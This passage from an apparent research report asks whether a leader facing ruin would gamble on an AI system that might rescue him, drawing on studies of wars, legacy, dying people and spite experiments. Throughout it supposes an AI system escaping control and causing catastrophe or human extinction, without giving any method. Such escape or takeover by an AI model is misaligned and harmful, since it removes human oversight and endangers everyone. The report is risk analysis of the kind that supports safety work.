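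Kings may have been reluctant to make war on a country where their daughters lived, but the same result could occur among rulers who felt nothing for their relatives, because family ties make it easier to bargain. Suppose two equally strong kings are quarreling over a province worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Each can expect 40 from fighting (an even chance of 100, minus 10), so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. But if the first king wrongly thinks he has an 80 percent chance of winning, he expects 70 from fighting and demands at least that. The second king won't give up more than 60, so they fight. A letter from the first king's daughter at the second king's court, describing the size of the army there, could correct the mistake and prevent the war if her father believed her, whether or not he loved her.

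Some royal daughters kept their fathers informed by letter. Catherine, a daughter of the Habsburg emperor Ferdinand, married King Sigismund Augustus of Poland and regularly told her father about her husband's dealings with Muscovy. A shared relative could also carry messages after ambassadors had left, and a ruler who might inherit his neighbor's lands had a reason not to burn them. Of the mechanisms that Benzell and Cooke discuss, only the use of a daughter as a hostage clearly requires affection, because it works only if her father would mind losing her.

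Family ties did not always make rulers more peaceful. Rulers who shared a recent ancestor, such as a grandparent, were if anything more likely to go to war with each other, probably because they had competing claims to the same thrones. Living relatives did not guarantee peace either. By the 1910s they connected more than 95 percent of pairs of European monarchs, yet Germany and Russia went to war in 1914 after Kaiser Wilhelm II and Tsar Nicholas II had exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky".

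For a doomed leader, the difference between affection and easier bargaining matters. Affection adds to *R*, what he would leave behind, and so gives him a reason to refuse the AI gamble. Easier bargaining might help him get surrender terms he trusts, which raises *q*, his chance of surviving defeat. But a well-informed relative can't help him if the enemy has already decided to hang him. Benzell and Cooke's data can't show how much of the effect came from affection and how much from easier bargaining.

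Benzell and Cooke cite research showing that early modern monarchs faced almost no personal risk, even when they lost wars. Monarchs usually fought over provinces and successions, and both royal families could expect to survive the war.

### Heirs and rulers' time horizons

If wanting to leave power to their children makes rulers think further ahead, it might show in how they govern. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a king who expects his family to succeed him has a reason to care about the country's condition after his death. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2017) models this idea and tests it on leaders in office between 1874 and 2004.

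In their model, governing well costs the ruler some effort, *c*, and having a child succeed him is worth *B* to him. The powerful people who choose the next ruler might be nobles, generals or party officials. They will accept even an unpopular heir if the parent governed well. If he governed badly, they will accept the heir only if the heir happens to be popular, which has probability *π*. Good government therefore raises the heir's chance of succeeding from *π* to 1, and the ruler makes the effort if

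(1 − *π*)*B* > *c*.

Suppose a ruler values his son's succession at 10, and the son has a 60 percent chance of getting the throne even if the ruler governs badly. If governing well would make the succession certain, it is worth 4 to the ruler, and he will do it if he gives up less than 4 by doing so. Where courts and a legislature already force the ruler to govern well, having an heir should make no difference to how he governs.

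Besley and Reynal-Querol counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country. About 6 percent of their 2,097 leaders qualified. Where legal and political limits on the leader were weak, the economy grew by an average of 1.9 percent a year under hereditary leaders and 0.9 percent under others. Adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends increased this gap to nearly 1.8 percentage points. Where the limits were strong, there was no clear difference.

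Hereditary leaders also stayed in office for an average of 11.5 years, compared with about five for others, so they might have planned further ahead for their own benefit rather than their children's. But the difference in growth was still about 1.5 points after Besley and Reynal-Querol adjusted for leaders' ages and time in office. This doesn't prove that heirs have a separate effect, but it makes one more plausible.

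They warn against reading the result as cause and effect, because hereditary rule was more likely to end after several years of poor growth. This fits their model, in which elites drop a family that governs badly, but some dynasties may also have lasted because their economies were doing well for unrelated reasons. Growth is also a rough measure of concern for posterity, since a king may build railways to benefit his grandson or to raise next year's tax revenue.

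Even if Besley and Reynal-Querol are right about the cause, their model gives little reason to expect good behavior from doomed leaders. The ruler in it behaves well because doing so helps his child succeed him. If an enemy is about to abolish the monarchy, restraint can no longer secure the succession, and this reason for behaving well disappears. Only victory would save the throne, so the wish to pass it on, which once made him careful, may now make him gamble. That changes if the victors let the dynasty survive, as Hirohito came to expect in August 1945.

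The leaders in this study were mostly secure. In an average year, a country's hereditary rule had a less than 5 percent chance of ending. Their decisions put about a percentage point of economic growth at stake, which matters enormously over decades, but a later government can recover it.

### What prolonged wars say about concern for the nation

Leaders who keep fighting losing wars are much closer to being doomed. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared what happened after defeat to the leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which fall in between. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous. Such leaders gain nothing personally by accepting a moderate defeat while they still can. Wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers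 on both sides. Goemans later wrote that this explains why the leaders of both Germany and Russia kept fighting in the First World War after realizing they were losing.

Civil wars show a similar pattern. Using a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, compared government and rebel leaders who were held responsible for the war with those who could more easily avoid blame. Leaders held responsible were more likely to be punished if the war went badly. They were also less likely to end the war or make concessions, and their wars more often ended in total defeat or a major victory.

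Prorok's main case is Angola, where several attempts at a settlement failed in the 1980s and 1990s. She attributes much of the failure to leaders' fear of punishment. The rebel leader Jonas Savimbi fought on even as his chances of winning shrank. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and by early April his movement had signed a peace agreement. His followers' cause had barely changed in those weeks, so it was probably not the only thing that had kept the war going.

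Savimbi might still have been unusually stubborn. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014) provides better evidence that leaders respond to their own prospects. It compares civil wars before and after the arrest of Augusto Pinochet in 1998. Before the arrest, leaders responsible for atrocities fought wars about as long as those of other leaders. Afterwards, when they could depend less on a comfortable exile, their wars lasted significantly longer. If these leaders were simply more callous or fanatical than others, their wars should have been longer in both periods. Other things in world politics also changed around that time, but the timing fits the explanation that they fought on because they had lost a safe way out.

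Debs and Goemans (2010) reach the same conclusion in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, arguing that the milder the consequences of losing office, the more a leader is willing to concede for peace.

So some leaders do let their countries go on suffering to improve their own chances. Such leaders can still care a great deal about their people and be unwilling to accept unlimited destruction, because a longer war usually harms only a small part of what a leader values.

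Suppose a president will be executed if he makes peace now. Another year of fighting would give him a 10 percent chance of survival and would destroy 2 percent of everything he values in his country. If *V* is the value he puts on the country, with his own life again set at 1, he fights on when

0.10 > 0.02*V*,

which is true whenever *V* is below 5. A president with a *V* of 4 would therefore fight on. He would also die to save his country from certain destruction. And if the country was sure to survive his defeat, he would refuse an AI gamble with a 30 percent chance of saving him and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, since he would need a *V* of only 3 to do so. A president with a *V* of 2 would fight on and also take the AI gamble. Someone who saw only that both men had prolonged the war could not tell them apart.

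A leader seldom has to accept a year's losses in advance. He decides to hold out until the next offensive, or until an ally responds, and each time he can tell himself that he will stop if that fails. If an AI system escaped control, he would not have the chance to stop later. He may also believe that a better peace would make up for the country's losses, in which case he is not putting himself above the nation by fighting on. Goemans, Prorok and Krcmaric measured how long leaders fought and what happened to them afterwards, but not what the leaders thought defeat would do to their people.

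A longer war also mostly harms soldiers at the front, while the leader's own family may be in no danger. Members of Congress supported conscription more readily once their own sons were safe, and there is no reason to expect dictators to behave better. Unlike a catastrophe that killed everyone, a war that kills a hundred thousand conscripts may leave the leader's children, capital and reputation mostly intact.

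These studies show that a leader's patriotism should offer only limited reassurance. Many leaders in real danger of prison or death accepted large, visible and nearly certain harm to their own people for a modest chance of saving themselves. Of all the people in the statistical studies, these leaders faced the dangers most like a doomed leader's. But they were not risking anything close to extinction, since nearly every country that lost such a war continued to exist. The harm from an AI gamble would be far greater, but it would also be uncertain, and a leader could more easily refuse to believe in it.

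### Presidents' self-image

Wars may also last longer because of a leader's vanity. In *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration*, Harden studied American presidents and the eleven wars between states the country fought from 1897 to 2008. He estimated each president's grandiose narcissism, a mixture of entitlement and an inflated view of oneself, from a distance because he couldn't give them a questionnaire. Psychologists treat it as a trait that everyone has to some degree, distinct from a personality disorder. American involvement in a war tended to last longer under more narcissistic presidents.

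Harden argues that a narcissistic president wants to look tough and competent, so he is reluctant to leave a war without something he can present as a win. Such a president also believes that his own resolve or charm will turn things around, and he pays less attention to battlefield losses that suggest otherwise. He takes it personally when the enemy rejects his terms, and Harden thinks he may then refuse to adjust them "out of spite". Harden illustrates the difference by contrasting Dwight Eisenhower's handling of the Korean War with Richard Nixon's handling of Vietnam.

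The finding is suggestive at best. It rests on only eleven wars, and Vietnam was so long that it could greatly affect the result by itself. Harden tried to allow for this by controlling for a combination of military strategies that in practice singles out Vietnam. But when he used a different standard method of analyzing how long wars last, the effect of narcissism fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in most of his calculations, though it often came close.

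Harden also writes that most leaders will sacrifice their historical image for the good of their country, but this is a starting assumption of his argument, not something he measured. Narcissism is also not quite the same as a legacy motive. A narcissist wants admiration now, whereas laboratory studies of legacy examine what people want to leave behind when they are gone. A president who strongly wants to be remembered well could conclude that ending a bad war early would improve his place in history.

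Still, Harden's study is evidence that concern for reputation does not always restrain leaders. A vain leader who is losing a war must choose between certain humiliation and a chance of glory, and people will be around to judge him either way. But an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to admire him. On that reasoning, even a very vain leader should refuse the gamble, provided he sees the danger clearly.

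The traits Harden describes make that less likely. A president who is sure he can control the system where others would fail will overestimate the chance of rescue and underestimate the danger, and those mistakes can outweigh even a very strong concern for his reputation.

None of the presidents in Harden's study was close to being doomed. If a war went badly, they risked losing an election or being judged poorly by historians, but they could expect to retire at home rather than be executed. Their wars killed very large numbers of people, but no president had to choose between his own life and the survival of everyone else.

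## Thought experiments and studies on caring about the world after one's death

Philosophers have used thought experiments to ask how much people care whether humanity outlives them. The best-known attempt is by Samuel Scheffler of New York University, in his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*. He uses "the afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He doesn't believe anyone survives death, and he writes mainly about people who agree.

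### Scheffler's two cases

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be dismayed even though they would not live to see it, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher would know that a cure might not be found in time, and that even an immediate cure would help patients only for a short time. Scheffler also expects that couples would be less inclined to have children, but that friendship and relief from severe pain would still matter.

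Part of the dismay would be for particular people who would die young. To exclude that part, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still reach old age, yet suicides increase and most people become apathetic. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, and he calls this the afterlife conjecture.

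Scheffler compares the infertile world with our own. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that no one will live after them, yet people there regard their situation as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in one respect, the existence of unborn strangers matters more to people than their own survival or that of the people they love.

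Scheffler's main claim is that people need to believe in humanity's future in order to go on caring about their own lives. It doesn't follow that they would do more to save humanity than to save themselves, and a doomed leader's decision depends on which he would do more to save.

Scheffler takes up that question only briefly. He imagines choosing between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long afterwards, and living longer as the last person on Earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitation, but mainly because a life without other people seems worthless to him, so he doesn't count this as altruism. In a footnote he gives a better test, which the philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested to him. The person who chooses the longer life now reaches old age, and humanity perishes only then, so loneliness can't explain a decision to die sooner. Scheffler doesn't say what he would choose in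 this case.

Kolodny's choice is close to a doomed leader's, except that in Kolodny's the extinction is certain. Anyone who would choose to die sooner has an *R* above 1, but refusing the AI gamble at the usual odds requires an *R* above 3. So even if everyone chose to die sooner in Kolodny's case, some of them could still take the AI gamble.

### The replies of Frankfurt, Wolf and later critics

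Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, two philosophers who replied to Scheffler in the book, thought he exaggerated how much would stop mattering. Frankfurt argued that people would still care about anything they value for its own sake, such as music or friendship. A painter could take great satisfaction in a picture that nobody would see after the asteroid struck. He thought people do need an audience, but that it could be their contemporaries. *Humanity's collective future animates environmentalism*, by the physicist Socolow (2013), quotes him as saying that what matters is that there are others "in some way aware of us".

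Wolf expected people to be shocked and then recover. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she saw no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it" and go on making beautiful things and helping one another. She was arguing partly about how people ought to react, while Scheffler was predicting how they would. Both could be right if most people would despair but would be mistaken to do so.

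Wolf and Frankfurt also denied that the cases reveal much unselfishness. If the end of humanity would make my life pointless, I have a selfish reason to hope it doesn't happen. Mark Johnston, reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, adds that this reason might cover only the next few generations. On that view, a leader might worry about an AI system that could kill everyone next month but hardly at all about one that might take control over the course of the next two centuries.

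Johnston also objects that something can be necessary for everything a person values without mattering more than those things. Nobody could value anything if the Big Bang had not happened, but it would be absurd to say that people care more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler anticipates a version of this objection and answers that, unlike oxygen or a mineral in the diet, the survival of humanity also matters to people in its own right. That may be true, but how it compares with their own survival then depends on how much they value it in its own right, and his cases don't measure that.

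Hiller (2023) raises a logical objection in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*. He describes a traveler crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples does little harm while the oranges last. Losing the oranges as well would be fatal, but this doesn't show that oranges are worth more, since the traveler could have lost them first. The people in James's novel likewise lack both a much longer life for themselves and a generation to follow them, so we can't infer from their despair which they would rather have.

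Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would accept an indefinitely long life for everyone now alive even if it meant that nobody came afterwards, and he says psychologists should investigate this. His logical point is sound and invalidates Scheffler's comparison between the two losses, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that people care to some extent about what happens after they die.

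The novel is weak evidence for either side. *If there is no afterlife does anything matter*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that James's hero, Theo, was numb before the births stopped and recovers because he falls in love. Hiller adds that society in the book breaks down partly because people hoard goods for an old age in which nobody will look after them.

### Whether the argument reaches a doomed leader

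The selfish reason that Wolf and Frankfurt identify gives a leader who expects to die soon little reason to refuse the gamble. A researcher of 35 who learned about the asteroid might find that the next forty years had lost much of their point, but a president who expects to be hanged in a month has only that month left to be affected. He also wouldn't have to live with the knowledge that humanity is finished, because if the gamble succeeds, he and everyone else go on living, and if it ends in extinction, he dies with them. Only concern for other people's survival in its own right could give him a strong reason to refuse.

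Scheffler's comparison also leaves out news of imminent death, which such a leader has received. Altshuler argues in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that ordinary mortality doesn't upset people's plans because they made those plans knowing roughly how long they would live. Learning that they are about to die upsets those plans badly. How calmly healthy people accept that they will die someday is therefore a poor guide to how a ruler behaves when the enemy reaches the suburbs.

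Altshuler thinks people care about posterity largely because they partly survive through the children, works and memories they leave behind. These "traces" go on affecting others. This motive is self-regarding, but it could restrain a leader better than the wish to make the rest of his life meaningful does, because it concerns what happens after his death, and extinction would erase every trace of him.

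But defeat can weaken this motive. Scheffler suggests that people find the future less bleak when it will contain their families, their nations and others who share their values, so that dying is like leaving a party early. A defeated leader may expect the victors to ban his party, rename the streets and teach schoolchildren to despise him. He might then see the future as belonging to strangers or enemies. He would still have a reason to refuse the gamble if he would rather be hated than forgotten, but some rulers may prefer to be forgotten.

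Writers disagree about how much people need their successors to resemble them. Frankfurt thinks it matters a lot that later generations respond to what people now do and make. Socolow admits that he would value humanity's future less if he knew all science would stop by 2100. But he also imagines a distant descendant who prefers to live underground in the desert for years at a time, and he is still glad she will exist. A leader with Socolow's attitude would have a reason to spare even a future that his enemies controlled.

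Johnston describes a harder case, in which someone's tribe makes up half of humanity and can no longer have children. That person can save the tribe's living members, but only if humanity goes extinct a few generations after they die. Johnston doesn't know what he would choose, though he knows of "tribalists" who would mourn the tribe more. A nationalist leader who expects the victors to massacre his people might reason the same way, although an AI catastrophe would kill his people too.

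Scheffler doesn't claim that everyone has the attitudes he describes. In James's novel, a few people escape the general despair because they lack imagination or are too egotistical for any outside disaster to affect them. Such people are probably more common among rulers who cling to power to the end than among readers of philosophy. Harden's work on narcissistic presidents gives some support for this. Scheffler also warns that belief in a life after death may reconcile people too easily to the end of life on Earth. A ruler who expects paradise for himself and his followers could take comfort in that belief.

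### How bad ordinary people think extinction would be

Scheffler's argument relies on his own guesses about how people would react. Schubert, Caviola and Faber, researchers at Oxford, asked people directly about a related question in *The psychology of existential risk* (2019). They surveyed 2,507 people drawn from the British and American public and British students. Participants thought human extinction needed to be prevented, but most did not think it uniquely bad.

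The test came from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. The first is clearly the best and the last clearly the worst, but participants were asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the difference between the second and third. Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk* that Parfit expected most people to choose the first difference because they would think of the individual victims. Parfit chose the second because only extinction takes away the entire human future.

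In the main experiment, most people who read the plain version answered as Parfit expected, and only about 23 percent said that the second difference was greater. The share rose to about 47 percent when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, which is close to the situation in James's novel. It reached about 50 percent when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 percent when they told them that humanity, if it survived, would have a future far better than the present.

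Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to focus on immediate death and suffering. In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that killed 80% of them would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion. Someone who counted only deaths would therefore say that the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller catastrophe was four times as large as the difference between the smaller catastrophe and extinction.

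The 23 percent figure doesn't show that people are indifferent to extinction. A doomed leader is comparing an ordinary defeat with a catastrophe that might kill everyone, and a person who cares only about the eight billion deaths already has an enormous reason to avoid the catastrophe. The figure does suggest that most people give little weight to future generations unless somebody mentions them. Half the participants gave them decisive weight after a short prompt, so an adviser who raised the subject might make some difference.

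The effect of describing a wonderful future is less encouraging, because a leader who is losing a war is unlikely to expect one after his defeat. He may think the world will belong to people he hates, and might therefore see less to lose. The participants were also judging imaginary disasters from a safe distance, and could call extinction terrible without giving anything up to prevent it.

### Reminders of death and generosity to later generations

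Experiments on legacy come closer to measuring what people would give. People usually give less to future strangers than to present ones. Wade-Benzoni (2006), in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, predicted that thinking about death would reverse this. She drew on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death by attaching themselves to something that will outlast them. Giving to later generations does this better than giving to people who will die at about the same time as the giver.

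Wade-Benzoni, Tost, Hernandez and colleagues (2012), in *It's Only a Matter of Time*, tested whether reminding people of death changes how they allocate resources to others. In one experiment, participants read about either a fatal accident or a neutral subject, then decided how much of a possible lottery prize to give to charity. One charity helped people in need now, and the other worked for people in the future. Participants who had read the neutral article favored the present-day charity, as expected, while those who had read about a death favored the future-oriented one.

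Herbert reports in *Legacy in Mind* that, in a second experiment, the reminder made people more generous because they hoped to connect with those who would inherit the future and to live on through them. This hope is what this report calls the legacy motive, and it is much like the wish to leave traces that Altshuler describes.

Researchers later tested whether a wish for a legacy helps anyone outside the family. Across four studies with 3,656 participants, *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* (Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni, 2024) found that legacy motives led people to direct more of their wealth to collective causes instead of keeping it in the family. This finding contrasts with the behavior of the members of Congress who cared about the draft mainly while their own sons could be called up. A leader who thinks about his legacy might care about more people than one who thinks only about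 his children. But a bequest takes effect when the giver no longer needs the money, so it is one of the forms of generosity that require the least sacrifice.

None of these experiments required a sacrifice like the one a doomed leader would have to make for the future, since he may die if he refuses the AI gamble. Participants who read about a fatal accident were in no danger themselves. The sums were small, and much of the choice was between two groups of other people, so participants mostly gave up nothing extra by favoring the future.

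The experiments can therefore show whether a reminder of death raises or lowers people's concern for the world they leave behind, but not whether that concern becomes strong enough to stop a leader from taking the gamble. Suppose a reminder doubled a leader's *R* from 0.5 to 1, so that he valued the world he leaves behind as much as his own life instead of half as much. That would be a very large effect in a laboratory, but he would still take the gamble.

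The Association for Psychological Science's *Fear of Death Prompts Leaders to Look Towards the Future* applies the 2012 findings to leaders, but it also cites a review by Juhl and Routledge (2016), who found that reminders of death can cause anxiety and harm well-being. Terror management theory also predicts that such reminders make people defend their own nation and beliefs more fiercely. In a losing leader, that could strengthen his ambition for his cause (*G*) as much as his concern for what survives him.

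### What the replications retested

Larger studies have cast doubt on that second prediction, which a 1994 experiment had supported. Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked American students to write about their own death or about another subject. The students then read two essays, one praising the United States and one criticizing it, and judged the writer of each. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the writer who praised the country.

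*Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated this experiment at 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants after exclusions. The effect did not appear, either in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers or in those that worked out the procedure themselves. Supporters of the theory had objected that an earlier version of the analysis included laboratories with fewer participants than the plan required. Klein and colleagues concluded that the original result was either a false positive or dependent on conditions that are not fully understood or no longer exist.

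Many Labs 4 tried and failed to replicate the finding that thinking about death makes Americans favor someone who praises their country. This failure is a reason for caution about Wade-Benzoni and her colleagues' results, because their prediction came from the same theory and they used a similar reminder of death. It doesn't refute those results, because participants in Many Labs 4 didn't divide anything between present and future people, and nobody measured their wish to leave a legacy. The failure casts less doubt on Paek and colleagues' findings, which concern legacy motives directly and don't depend on the theory's account of death.

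In 2025, Rife and colleagues published a replication that tested an earlier step in terror management theory. Researchers at 22 laboratories repeated part of a 2012 study by David Trafimow and Jamie Hughes, which tested whether writing about death makes death-related thoughts come to mind more easily. Psychologists often measure this with word fragments, such as one that a person could complete as either "coffee" or "coffin". Writing about death did have this effect, and the effect was stronger when the test followed immediately than when it came after a delay. The theory usually predicts a stronger effect after a delay, because people first push such thoughts away and the thoughts return later.

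So a short writing task can make people think about death, which makes it less likely that such reminders fail simply because participants ignore them. But the 2025 study did not measure generosity, patriotism or concern for posterity, so it does not show what people do once they are thinking about death. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues' reversal is still plausible, but it needs its own large, independent test.

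### People who are close to death

People who are dying may be a better comparison for a ruler awaiting capture than people reminded of death by a writing task. Steinhauser and colleagues (2000) surveyed 340 seriously ill patients about what mattered to them at the end of life. About nine in ten said it was important not to burden their families, and nearly as many said it was important to be able to help others. Doctors who answered the same survey were much less likely to think helping others was important to dying patients.

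This is good evidence that serious illness doesn't generally make people indifferent to those they will leave behind. It provides little evidence about whether they care about strangers or future generations. The patients also only rated what mattered to them, and rating helping others as important is easier than giving something up to help them.

In *Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive*, Goranson and colleagues (2017) compared blog posts by patients dying of cancer or ALS, a fatal nerve disease, with posts by healthy people imagining that they were dying. They also compared the last words of death-row prisoners with last words made up by people outside prison. In both comparisons, the people actually facing death used more positive and less negative emotional language. The patients' posts became more positive as death approached.

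If Goranson and colleagues are right, people who imagine the end of their lives expect to feel worse than they would. This is another reason to distrust guesses about how anyone would behave in extreme situations, including Scheffler's guesses about the asteroid. The finding is also mildly reassuring about rulers, because most of the people studied weren't filled with bitterness as death approached, even when they were about to be executed.

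But cheerful or loving words are not the same as restraint. A prisoner makes his last statement in front of witnesses, often including his own family and his victim's. He has usually had years to get used to his sentence, while a president facing ruin may have had only weeks to adjust. And nothing the prisoner says can harm more than a few people, so he can express goodwill without having to resist any temptation.

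The dying patients and the prisoners also had almost no chance of saving themselves at someone else's expense. The same was true of the Shah, who could not have cured his cancer by crushing a revolt. When *p* is zero, a person without spite who cares even slightly about others will refuse to risk a catastrophe. A leader who thinks an AI system might still rescue him does not believe *p* is zero. He may give up the gamble calmly once he is sure that nothing can save him, but until then, unlike these patients and prisoners, he has a reason to take it.

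## Studies of spite and of behaviour when nothing has consequences

Dying patients and condemned prisoners can seldom do much harm, but players of an online game can attack one another. In February 2012, thousands of them had little reason not to, because the developers were about to erase the game's world. Their behaviour gives some idea of how common spite is among ordinary people, as do laboratory games in which people can destroy a stranger's money and surveys that ask whether society should burn.

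### The last days of a game world

ArcheAge is a fantasy game from the Korean company XLGames in which players fight, farm, trade and build houses. Before releasing it, the company ran an eleven-week trial, then deleted every character and everything the players had made. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analyzed about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did during the trial, treating its last days as a stand-in for the end of the world.

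The game treats killing a player of the same character race as murder and punishes the killer, but those punishments no longer mattered once the world was about to disappear. Murders became more common, relative to permitted fights, in roughly the last third of the trial. But only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks, about 0.4 percent of everyone who had taken part (the share among those still playing was probably higher). Some of the 334 had killed throughout the trial, while others became much more violent near the end. Players who stayed to the end sent more messages and formed more small groups on their last day, and the groups' public chat did not become more negative.

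On their last day, players largely stopped making long-term efforts such as finishing quests and improving their characters. Kang and colleagues contrast this with a saying they attribute to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would go to pieces tomorrow. Players also tried to make more items than usual, apparently because failed attempts no longer mattered to them, which resembles, on a tiny scale, the gamble that tempts a leader with nothing to lose.

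Losing the future made most players stop working for it, but it did not make them want to hurt anyone, so their reaction was closer to indifference than to spite. Even the drop in effort was not quite indifference to others, because every character vanished at the same moment, leaving nobody to be indifferent to.

Players who quit early, while the game went on without them, are a better comparison for a doomed leader. Kang and colleagues studied 6,242 quitters and 3,150 players who stayed to the end, all of whom had behaved unusually on their last day. They ranked the game's actions by how strongly each tended to increase on that day. Killing other players ranked sixth for the quitters and 48th for those who stayed. This result is less reassuring, because the quitters' victims had to live with the consequences. But the quitters had chosen to leave, probably because they had lost interest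 in the game, whereas a leader usually loses power against his will and cares a great deal about it.

A game is weak evidence about rulers. A player whose character is murdered loses some time and perhaps some possessions, and many players presumably killed for fun. XLGames later ran another trial and then released the game, so nobody lost it for good. University at Buffalo's *People remain calm as the world ends, video game study suggests* (2017) adds that the players knew the company was monitoring them. Ah Reum Kang, the study's lead author, says there that the consequences were "purely virtual", though she considers the data about as close as anyone can get to a real end-of-the-world scenario. No player had to choose whether to save himself by putting everyone else at risk, as a doomed leader would.

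### Destroying a stranger's money

Economists can measure spite more cleanly by letting people destroy each other's real earnings. In many of these "money-burning" experiments, some players start out richer than others, so the destruction may come from envy. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed that motive with their "joy-of-destruction" game. Forty students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round of ratings, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost or gain to themselves.

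In the open version, the partner could see how much money the student had destroyed. Students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions, mostly in the early rounds. In the hidden version, a random draw also removed some of the partner's money, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student had destroyed any. Students then did so in 39.4 percent of decisions. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, had restrained students in the open version.

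Students who had earned less did not destroy more, so envy is an unlikely explanation. In the hidden version, students who had just lost a lot did not destroy more either, so revenge is also unlikely. Destruction jumped in the final round of both versions, when the partner could no longer respond. A doomed leader is in something like a final round, though forty students and 80 cents are a weak basis for predicting what he would do.

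Some students may also have expected their partner to attack and wanted to attack first. In Abbink and Herrmann's *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2009), people played only once and had to pay to destroy their partner's money. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of this research, report that 25.8 percent still destroyed money when it might have been lost by chance anyway, compared with 10 percent when there was no such risk. More than half of those who destroyed money in the first group expected their partner to do the same to them.

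Fear seems to explain much of what looks like spite. The review describes an experiment by Abbink and de Haan in which a player could pay to wipe out a partner's savings and make the partner unable to strike back. When only one player had this power, nobody used it. When both had it, the rate of destruction was 77.8 percent. Other experiments in which only one side could attack found rates from 4 to about 15 percent. These one-sided games give the best estimate of spite because the player who can attack has nothing to fear, and they suggest that only a minority of people act out of spite. A leader at war has much to fear, so an outsider could easily mistake his fear for malice.

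Sharing responsibility can also make people more destructive. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, found that 4 percent of Slovak students spent money to destroy a stranger's money when they decided alone. When three students each made a secret choice and the experimenters picked one at random to count for the group, 13 percent chose to destroy. The figure was 7 percent when members could see each other's choices and 2 percent when they had to talk and agree. In a large national sample of adults, people were again more destructive when being in a group obscured their individual responsibility.

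A leader who hands his forces to an AI system might have a similar excuse, since he would not order a catastrophe himself and could tell himself that the machine had caused whatever followed. Having to persuade his ministers first might restrain him, as discussion restrained the students. Nobody has tested either idea on an AI handover, but both seem plausible.

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, analysed 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' money in about 30 percent of the decisions where they could. This rate doesn't measure how many people are spiteful, because many of the games left room for envy or revenge. It ranged from 14 percent in games built around cooperation to 60 percent in games where players could take turns stealing from each other. Bauer and colleagues warn that the standard game may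 overstate spite because players can only harm or do nothing. When they added an option to help, fewer people chose to harm.

It is unclear whether losing makes people more spiteful. In several experiments in Jeon and Mago's review, people destroyed more when an unfair procedure had left them behind. *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* found the opposite, that people burned more money when they were ahead. Outside the laboratory, hardship seems to increase spite. Among herders in southern Namibia, 40 percent of those from areas with poor yields destroyed another person's money, compared with 23 percent of those from better areas. In Indonesia, people who had lived through the long civil conflict in Aceh were more likely to destroy money, especially if it belonged to someone from another ethnic group. A wartime leader probably has more in common with these herders and survivors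 than with students in Tilburg.

None of these experiments measured how strong spite can become. Someone who pays 10 cents to destroy 50 cents of a stranger's money does not necessarily wish the stranger dead. The results suggest that *K*, the model's spite term, is above zero for some people, but they do not show whether it is a millionth of the value those people put on their own lives or greater than that value.

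### The "need for chaos"

In surveys, researchers can ask about destruction on a scale they could never offer in an experiment. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define the need for chaos as a desire to start afresh by destroying the established order. They measure it by asking people how far they agree with seven statements, including "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things" and a call to burn society down. Even the statement closest to an AI catastrophe leaves survivors, since it describes fantasizing about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

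Most people reject these statements. In a survey of about a thousand American adults, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021) surveyed 12,250 people in four countries and used a statistical method to group people with similar answers.

| Country | High Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | Low Chaos |
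|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 10% | 17% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 13% | 15% | 70% |
| Canada | 10% | 8% | 16% | 66% |
| Australia | 8% | 11% | 21% | 60% |

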